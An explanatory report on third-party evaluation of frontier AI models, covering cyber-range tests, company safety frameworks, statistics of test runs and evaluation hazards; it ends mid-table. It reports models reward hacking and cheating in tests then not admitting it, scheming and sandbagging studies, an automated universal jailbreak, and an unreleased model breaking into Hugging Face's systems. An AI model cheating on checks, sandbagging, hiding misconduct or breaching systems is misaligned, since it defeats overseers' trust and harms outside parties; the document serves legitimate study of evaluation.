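# Third-party evaluation of AI systems as a basis for global security governance

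## What third-party evaluation of AI is and who does it

Third-party evaluation of artificial intelligence is the testing of an AI system by a body that neither built nor sells it. An evaluation is a structured test that produces evidence about what a system can do, what it tends to do, or what its protections stop it from doing. Most of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which come from a few developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The testers are government institutes, nonprofits, specialist companies and academics.

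Governments care about these tests because they and the companies have come to favour conditional rules, which typically require a developer to put stronger protections around a model or hold it back if it turns out to have some dangerous ability. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out that these "if-then commitments" rely on accurate evaluations, as does any other form of governance based on capabilities. If a test misses an ability, the rule never comes into force, and the developer can keep its promise while the danger goes unmanaged. A test that exaggerates an ability also does harm, because people will take the next warning less seriously. Open Philanthropy judged that capability evaluations were not on track for the role people expected them to play.

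### What evaluators test

Evaluators use capability tests to try to find out what a model can do when someone wants it to. They focus on hacking, chemistry and biology, and autonomous work, in which a model acts as an "agent" and uses software tools to carry out long tasks without a human involved at each step.

Safeguards are the filters, monitors, access limits and other protections around a model, and the way to test them is to attack them. The list of publications in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* includes an example from February 2026: an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's protections across many different requests. It worked against the best-defended systems. (The institute, UK AISI for short, is the British government's testing body.)

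A model's tendencies are what it does without anyone asking for it. Capability scores don't measure them, since a model that is able to deceive its users may do so often or never. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, covers tests of strategic deception, sabotage and "scheming", the covert pursuit of a goal against the wishes of the people in charge, in *Scheming research*. In December 2024 it reported that several of six frontier models could scheme when it strongly nudged them towards a goal. Measuring tendencies is the least settled part of the field. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that when a model does well on a developer's own tests, it is hard to tell whether training just taught it to game them.

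Evaluation methods differ a lot in cost. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in October 2024, describes the institute's own methods. The cheapest is a set of questions whose answers another language model marks against a rubric written by experts. Agent tasks give the model tools and a job to finish. In red teaming, human specialists probe the model by hand, which gives more depth but less breadth, and they usually try each scenario only once. Uplift studies cost the most and measure how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with other resources such as a web search. The institute warned against basing strong claims on the automated tests alone, since they do not mirror how people use a model.

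### One hacking test, from task to published claim

In a "capture the flag" task, the evaluator sets up a computer system with a weakness in it and hides a short string of text, the flag, where an intruder could reach it only by exploiting that weakness. The evaluator tells the model to find the flag and gives it a harness, which is software that lets it run commands, keep notes and retry. The model solves the task if it returns the right string, which a few lines of code can check without human judgement. Models don't behave identically every time, so the evaluator runs each task several times and uses the average over tasks of similar difficulty as the score.

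In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a suite of capture-the-flag tasks. On expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Because each task tests only one skill, while a real intrusion involves dozens of steps across many machines, the institute had also built a "cyber range", a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

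From this evidence, UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once somebody had given it access to the network. The institute declined to say whether the model could break into a well-defended system, because the range had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm.

That gap took eight months to close. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported on Zero Energy, a cyber range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026), while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 out of 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five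 hours*, 2026). The evaluators had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get out of them.

### When a result deserves trust

Researchers judge evaluation results using four ideas from the older experimental sciences, each of which concerns a different way an evaluation can go wrong.

An evaluation has internal validity if the score came about in the way the evaluator thinks it did. A model that finds the flag in a file somebody forgot to delete gets the same point as one that broke in. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A month earlier METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, had found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depended heavily on how it chose to detect and treat cheating, so the figure partly reflects METR's judgement.

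Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. UK AISI has a second range, Cooling Tower, for attacks on industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed it because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so the failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

External validity is whether a result holds outside the test. An AI system that succeeds on The Last Ones may still fail against a bank whose security team is watching the network.

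A result is reproducible if another team that runs the same test gets the same result. Ten attempts is a small sample, and with three successes the exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 30%, a second team making ten attempts would see one success or none about one time in seven. Results also depend on the budget. UK AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and the model was still improving when it reached that limit, so a team with less money would probably have found it less capable.

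Much of the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 account is advice on guarding against such failures. It says evaluators should start from a specific path to harm and design the test to fit it. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should sound like a novice's and could come from recordings of real novices. Evaluators should also put effort into elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model is capable of by rewording prompts, training the model further on similar tasks, getting round its safeguards or giving it better tools. The institute admitted it was still far from being able to claim that it could get as much out of a model as a determined attacker would. Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if evaluators tune their methods on the tasks they later use for scoring, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate. It gives partial credit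 for unfinished attempts so that it can detect an ability before it is fully developed. It also preregisters its evaluations by writing down the method, the scoring and the general form of the headline claims before the model arrives.

UK AISI sorted its tests into three tiers, with a worrying result in one tier triggering the next. The light tier consists of automated checks, which take a few days to run and up to two weeks with quality control and reporting. The standard tier includes some manual work and takes one to two weeks. The deep tier involves full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, and takes several weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks before a release. Based on UK AISI's timings, they can do little more than run the light tier in that time.

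The institute also said the science was still too young for outside evaluation to serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a system is safe.

### From the first outside tests to "security" and "measurement"

Outside testing of frontier models is only a few years old. TIME reported that Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she felt that a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. Her group, then part of the Alignment Research Center and now METR, tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. OpenAI dates its work with outside testers from that launch. Lawmakers and executives later became more supportive of testing models for danger, but Barnes told TIME that the plan might be "betting the house" on tests that did not exist yet.

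Governments became involved around the time of the summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has been evaluating frontier systems since that month, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly. They published their first joint pre-deployment evaluations that November and December, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

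At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards must apply, so a test result showing that a model had reached a threshold was now supposed to trigger those safeguards. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union recognised that governments had a part to play in setting the thresholds.

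In 2025 the British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names. The British body became the AI Security Institute on 14 February, and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the standards agency NIST. The institutes' joint network later dropped the word too, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), with a new focus on the science underlying the tests. The new names show that governments wanted testing for national security and usable standards. But UK AISI has continued to publish studies of chatbots and voters, persuasion, and flattery by models, alongside its work on hacking and biology.

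### Who tests in late 2026

Developers still do most of the testing themselves. They have the fullest access to the model, and they publish selected results in a system card, the report that accompanies a release. The usual objection is that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves," as Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence said at a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

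Developers also invite or hire outside evaluators. METR specialises in autonomous work, Apollo Research in scheming, SecureBio in biology, and Transluce in understanding model behaviour. Irregular, a security company, tests models' hacking ability. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation run with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Twelve research organisations now belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, though *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) disputes how independent many of them are.

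Until recently, third-party evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before then. It proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as the first four. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the access fell well short of what OpenAI had promised.

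Government institutes are the third group, and UK AISI and CAISI are the most prominent. Unlike nonprofits, they can draw on secret intelligence about real attackers. The two sometimes work together. TechInformed reported that in 2026 they jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

Independent researchers, finally, test without an invitation, mostly on products that anyone can use. They choose their own questions and carry the most legal risk. Speakers at the workshop that Stanford HAI co-organised noted that researchers who probe AI models for bias or harmful output mostly have none of the reporting channels, rewards and some legal protection available to people who look for security holes in ordinary software. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, had found ways to extract personal information in the training data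 from a model. He said it was often unclear whom to tell about such a flaw, since it could affect every company that had built a product on the model, and that his own procedure was essentially to write a paper and post it online.

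## Company safety frameworks: what follows when a dangerous capability is missed

The promises that developers made at Seoul take the form of frontier safety frameworks. In these documents, a company sets out in advance which abilities in a model would worry it, how it will test for them and what it will do if a test finds one. At least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of the science by an international panel of experts. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all follow much the same steps.

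### From threat scenario to release decision

A framework starts from a threat scenario, an account of how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Meta's scenarios are unusually concrete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reproduces one in which a model breaks into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish with no human help, for much less than criminals charge for the same service. Meta also names an ability that would make this possible, reliably solving complex capture-the-flag challenges at a professional level.

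The capability threshold turns the scenario into a level of ability that a test could detect. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model counts as Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and pairs them with levels of protection against theft from the research organisation RAND.

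Next the developer tests the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists two shared elements of this step: eliciting the model's full capabilities and setting a timetable for testing, such as during training and before and after deployment. The Korean company Naver commits to testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, but most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues studied commit to no regular schedule.

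The evaluation result determines which safeguards are required. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside evaluators can supply evidence but do not make the decision.

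OpenAI went through all of these steps in August 2026. On 6 August it concluded, from internal tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out hacking ability at the Critical level, its highest threshold, in its unreleased model Astra. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, paused internal work that fell short of the new security controls, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. After more tests, the company announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. Two days later, less than a month after the first warning, it released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections against harmful hacking, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

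Much then depends on whether the safeguards are good enough. One way to organise the evidence is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer can argue that the model cannot do the harmful thing, that the safeguards would stop it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

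OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out how the company applies evidence of this sort. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short, as the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Staff then use the model, which now has access to the internet and the company's Slack and source code. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk. Third parties test the most capable models at the last stage, before public release.

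### When the test misses

When testing misses a dangerous capability, the developer leaves the model at the lower safety level and doesn't apply the safeguards that the higher level requires. These include tighter protection against theft, restricted access, and often the monitoring that might have revealed the mistake.

Something close to this happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when an unreleased research model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody was monitoring the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to OpenAI underestimating what the model could do. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on staff use of frontier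 models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Neither account blames a particular failed test, so this is evidence about underestimating a model in general. But it illustrates what worries critics of weak evaluation, because underestimating the model left OpenAI without the monitoring that could have revealed the mistake.

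False alarms do harm too, and the same events give some idea of how much. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. The Hugging Face break-in would have justified some of this on its own, and the warning about Astra turned out to be right. But if the later tests had cleared the model, the company would have lost time, computing power and some trust in the next warning, for little benefit.

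A developer notices a false alarm about a dangerous capability at once, through delays and extra expense, while a missed capability mostly harms outsiders, and the harm may not appear for months. A company racing its competitors therefore has some reason to prefer tests that err towards finding nothing, even if everyone involved is honest. This is one of the better arguments for having a third party run the tests.

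### A worked example: twenty clean runs

Suppose a model completes a certain attack in 5% of runs, and an evaluator runs the test 20 times. The chance that all 20 runs fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, in which case the evaluator might well report that the model can't carry out the attack.

An evaluator who has seen 20 failures can also ask how high the true success rate might be. The usual way to set a 95% upper limit is to find the rate *p* at which 20 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

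(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 14%

Twenty clean runs are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds about one time in seven.

If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 99.4% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^100). An evaluator who makes fewer attempts with the same model is less likely to see it succeed.

More test runs would help, but they require more computation. The evaluator needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from the model with a 5% success rate. On The Last Ones, where the UK's AI Security Institute allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, a single test would need a budget of 5.9 billion tokens. Lowering the upper limit on the success rate to 1% takes 299 runs without a success, and even at a true rate of 1%, the attacker with 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

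These figures assume that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the next. Real attempts often share a target, which can make their outcomes dependent. In an extreme case, the model might always get into the 5% of company networks that have a flaw it can exploit, and never get into the others. An attacker who tries one randomly chosen network 100 times would then have a 5% chance of success, instead of the 99.4% calculated for independent attempts.

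Dependence between runs also greatly weakens the evaluator's evidence. Twenty runs against one test network now amount to a single observation, so the 95% upper limit on the share of vulnerable networks rises from 14% to 95%. An attacker who doesn't care whom they rob can make their attempts independent again by trying 100 different networks, which returns their chance of at least one success to 99.4%.

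Attempts can also affect each other. An attacker may learn from each failure, which raises the odds that a later attempt succeeds. A developer may also notice the failures and close the account. If it does so after ten attempts, an attacker with a 5% chance per attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, still assuming the attempts are independent. The 99.4% figure is therefore a fair estimate for an indiscriminate attacker whom nobody is watching, but a poor one for an attacker with a single, well-guarded target.

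### The evaluation gap

Extra runs only reduce the error from a small sample, and don't correct for differences between the test and the real world. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, the more than one hundred experts who prepared the 2026 International AI Safety Report think current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate how AI will perform in practice. This evaluation gap can arise because models produce inflated test results, or because the test environment differs materially from the one in which people use the model.

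Inflated scores lead to false alarms. Differences between a test and real conditions can raise or lower a score, and a single test can contain errors in both directions. On The Last Ones, for example, the absence of defenders made the attack easier than a real one, while the token limit restricted what the model could do. The score alone doesn't show which effect was larger. Changes to the test set-up can also move scores a lot without any change in the model.

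### What companies have put in writing

A framework could allow for all this by requiring enough runs, realistic attackers and a margin for error, but few do. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, working for SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ran from 0%, for a framework that did not mention it, to 100%. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

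| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of 12 companies | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The bottom row shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on each criterion. That score is 54% overall, three times the median, so companies could improve a good deal without any new science. The exception is the analysis and evaluation of risks, which includes the thresholds and their link to safeguards. Even the combined best practices score only 39% there.

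Several individual scores bear directly on missed capabilities. Eight of the 12 companies got 10% or less for numerical thresholds, and most relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. Five got zero on whether their elicitation would match what real attackers could do. None gave a measurable standard for safeguards, such as fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeeding. None promised not to interfere with the findings of external evaluators, a promise one would expect if outside testing is meant to be a check on the company.

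Stelling and colleagues also found that the stronger frameworks left companies ways out of their commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed themselves to judge their safeguards against what competitors were doing. Anthropic wrote that if another developer released a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, it might lower its own requirements, since it would be adding little to the total risk. This reasoning makes sense for a single company, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

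The benchmark is deliberately higher than anything the industry has achieved, so a score of 34% is not a failing grade. The researchers scored companies' documents, not their behaviour, so a careless company with well-written documents scores higher than a careful one with thin paperwork. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. It also removed the specific thresholds in its draft framework before publishing the final version, and Grok 4 exceeded those draft thresholds on hacking tests.

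The rankings are less reliable than the overall picture. SaferAI put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Some of the scored frameworks are also out of date. Anthropic replaced the scored version of its framework in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its own in August because models were reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023.

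### Can a test show that a capability is absent?

Better frameworks would not solve a more basic problem. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can show that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one. When a model fails to complete an attack, it may be incapable of it, or the evaluator may have given it the wrong tools.

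In their example, which is now old, GPT-4 Turbo first succeeded in 5% of cases on a test of exploiting a common type of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better tools, it succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and in all of them when it had several attempts. The 14% limit in the worked example does not rule out a higher success rate with better tools, because it applies only to the set-up the evaluator used.

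To assess the risk of misuse by people, evaluators don't need to find the true limit of a model's capabilities. They need to get more out of the model than any attacker would, and they can have advantages, such as a version without safety training or permission to train the model further. Barnett and Thiergart accepted this in principle but doubted that evaluators were good enough in practice, especially compared with a hostile state. They also pointed out that the advantage disappears once somebody steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The argument also fails for a model acting on its own, which might use its abilities better than its testers could, or deliberately underperform in the test.

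Another reply is to leave a margin by setting the alarm at an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that the two may not appear in that order, or with enough time between them. That time can be short. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). If a developer tested twice a year, the whole increase could have happened between tests.

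The most practical answer is for companies to strengthen safeguards when tests can't rule out a dangerous capability, without waiting for confirmation. OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards when it could no longer rule out the Critical level, nearly four weeks before it concluded that the model had reached that level. In December 2025, it had already said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in hacking.

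The weakness of this approach is that developers will be able to rule out fewer dangerous capabilities as models improve. The stronger safeguards will then apply to every new model, and what matters will be whether they work. Tests of safeguards have a similar limit, since an evaluator who fails to get past a filter has not shown that nobody can. The difference is that a developer running a model on its own servers can watch for failures, repair the filter and ban the user, none of which it can do once the weights are public. The objection is therefore correct that a test that finds no problem is a poor reason to relax protections. It is a much weaker argument against testing itself, and Barnett and Thiergart themselves think that tests can indicate the latest point at which somebody must act.

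### Who has to prove what

If-then commitments also face the political objection that they let a developer carry on until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. On this view, because experts disagree about whether the technology could cause a catastrophe, the company that wants to build it should have to show that it won't. Instead, the public has to show that each model is dangerous, through charities and government institutes. The arrangement looks worse because it is hard to prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The developer can carry on while the question is unresolved, and outsiders with limited access have to resolve it.

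The decision about Astra is a partial counterexample, since doubt counted against the model. Safety cases would go further by requiring the developer to argue that its model is safe before training continues. They would fully answer the objection if someone independent judged that argument. OpenAI currently sets the threshold, runs most of the tests, assesses the safeguards and decides on the release.

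Defenders of testing can also say that the burden of proof starts with the public whatever evaluators do. In most countries a company may build anything the law doesn't forbid, so people who want a law have to persuade legislators, and test results are some of the best evidence they have. American drug regulation developed in similar steps. Manufacturers have had to show since 1938 that a new drug is safe, and since 1962 that it works. If evaluators have already worked out how to test AI systems, legislators can make those tests compulsory. But voluntary tests could also make the industry look supervised and a law seem unnecessary, and it is hard to say whether they do more to help or hinder legislation.

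Legislation has so far made companies' safety commitments only partly enforceable. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. But each developer writes its own framework, and one that promises only that it "may consider" a pause has committed to very little. Stelling and colleagues also note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

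Moving the whole burden of proof would still leave open how much proof is enough. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized OpenAI for not making clear what level of assurance its safeguards against misuse would need. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But neither OpenAI nor any of the other 11 companies has stated what probability of such harm it would accept.

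## Outside tests of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5: what a reliable measurement requires

Developers rely largely on test scores to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but those scores depend on much besides the model, as outside tests from spring 2026 illustrate. Most of these tests were on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. METR more than halved its estimate of the software tasks GPT-5.4 could handle after discounting runs in which the model had cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a tenfold increase in budget raised models' scores on its simulated networks by up to 59%. When Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose, the model answered almost everything correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test.

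All three results appear in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators, published on 29 May 2026. OpenAI names five hazards. A model can score through a shortcut instead of doing the task (reward hacking), refuse the questions, already know the answers from its training data (contamination), or do badly on purpose (sandbagging). The fifth hazard is that the task itself can be broken. The score also depends on the budget and the harness, both of which the evaluator chooses.

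### METR's estimate for GPT-5.4

METR measures models by their "time horizon", and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The nonprofit has a suite of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

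P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted probability of success is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. With *b* = 1, it would be a quarter of *h*.

A six-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A six-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can replace an employee for most of a day. METR's tasks are tidy and self-contained, and the people it times are new to them, so they probably take longer than someone who already knew the project would.

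Before human review, GPT-5.4's successes implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours, according to OpenAI's guidance. Reviewers then found that some of those successes came from reward hacking, and excluding them lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. When METR (2026) updated its task suite in January, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, the correction was equivalent to a little over three months of AI progress.

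The correction was probably so large because METR has few very long tasks, so reclassifying a handful of successes as failures moves the whole curve. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite, and 13 hours is not far below that.

### How to score a run in which the model cheated

METR normally marks a cheating run as a failure. Under that rule, its June evaluation of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When METR discarded the cheating runs, the estimate rose to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours.

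Each rule has its own bias. A model may take a shortcut on a task it could have done honestly, so marking the run as a failure can make the model look too weak, and the 6-hour estimate for GPT-5.4 may be too low. Counting the run as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't show. Discarding the run also introduces bias, because models don't cheat at random. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

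METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it had to rely on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

The right rule also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A hacking test should not count tricks that work only on the scoring software, but it should count an unexpected route that would work on a real network, because a criminal doesn't care whether the test's designers had that route in mind.

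Cheating is common enough for this to matter in most tests. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute examined tried to cheat at least some of the time in its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. UK AISI found these attempts with an automated monitor that may miss some, so it treats its rates as lower bounds.

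Evaluators can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. In UK AISI's experiments, models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. The institute could not check whether this was true of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

The remaining way to catch cheating is for people to read transcripts. UK AISI reviews them by hand for every capability result it publishes. It believes that no model has cheated successfully in those results, but it can only catch the kinds of cheating it knows how to spot. In the United States, CAISI built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. METR's runs for one model should in theory take about a day, but repairs, restarts and review usually extend the process to one to two weeks or more.

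### What ten times the budget buys

The 59% figure comes from AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. UK AISI tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a company network, and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 came out too late to be included. Performance rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget grew by a given factor, and raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. A 59% gain would take a model from an average of 10 of the 32 steps to about 16. The operator needed no special skill to get these gains, only money for more tokens.

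Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so even the higher scores are lower bounds. AISI's follow-up across several fields, *More compute, more capability*, reports that no model finished The Last Ones on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no AI system could take over the network. AISI reported in May that GPT-5.5 took it over in 3 of 10 attempts.

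UK AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time the task takes a human, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these matter most to anyone worried about autonomous attacks. The institute put the 80% time horizon of the best models on its hacking tasks at about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and at about 14 hours with 50 million.

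The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the previous year, UK AISI's trend line for hacking was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the horizon seemed to double every five months in tests with the smaller budget, it would double about every three with the larger one, a big difference to a government deciding how long it has to prepare.

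More tokens don't raise scores on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. UK AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit.

To work out how much an evaluator should spend, the institute is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which using more tokens no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. It is also trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. OpenAI suggests also reporting the expected cost of one success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs $200 and succeeds 5% of the time, a success costs $4,000 on average. Many criminal groups could afford that, even though a 5% success rate sounds reassuring.

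### The harness

A model with no way to save notes or retry a failed command may fail a long task it could otherwise finish. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which keeps the relevant information from earlier steps as the record of a long run grows. A harness without compaction therefore underestimates the capability of a model like this.

The choice of harness can change a model's score dramatically. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets it carry forward notes. With a harness that also preserved its reasoning between requests and used compaction, it scored 99.9%, and the cost of the run fell from $26,000 to $19,000. Depending on which score they saw, a reader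 could conclude that the benchmark was still hard or that it had been solved.

Harness and budget are both part of elicitation. METR adjusts its harness for each model and, like UK AISI, makes those adjustments on tasks it does not use for scoring.

### Which set-up supports which claim

OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim that need different set-ups, so the most powerful harness and the largest budget are not always the right choice.

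| Claim | Set-up it needs | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | The model looks weaker than it is |
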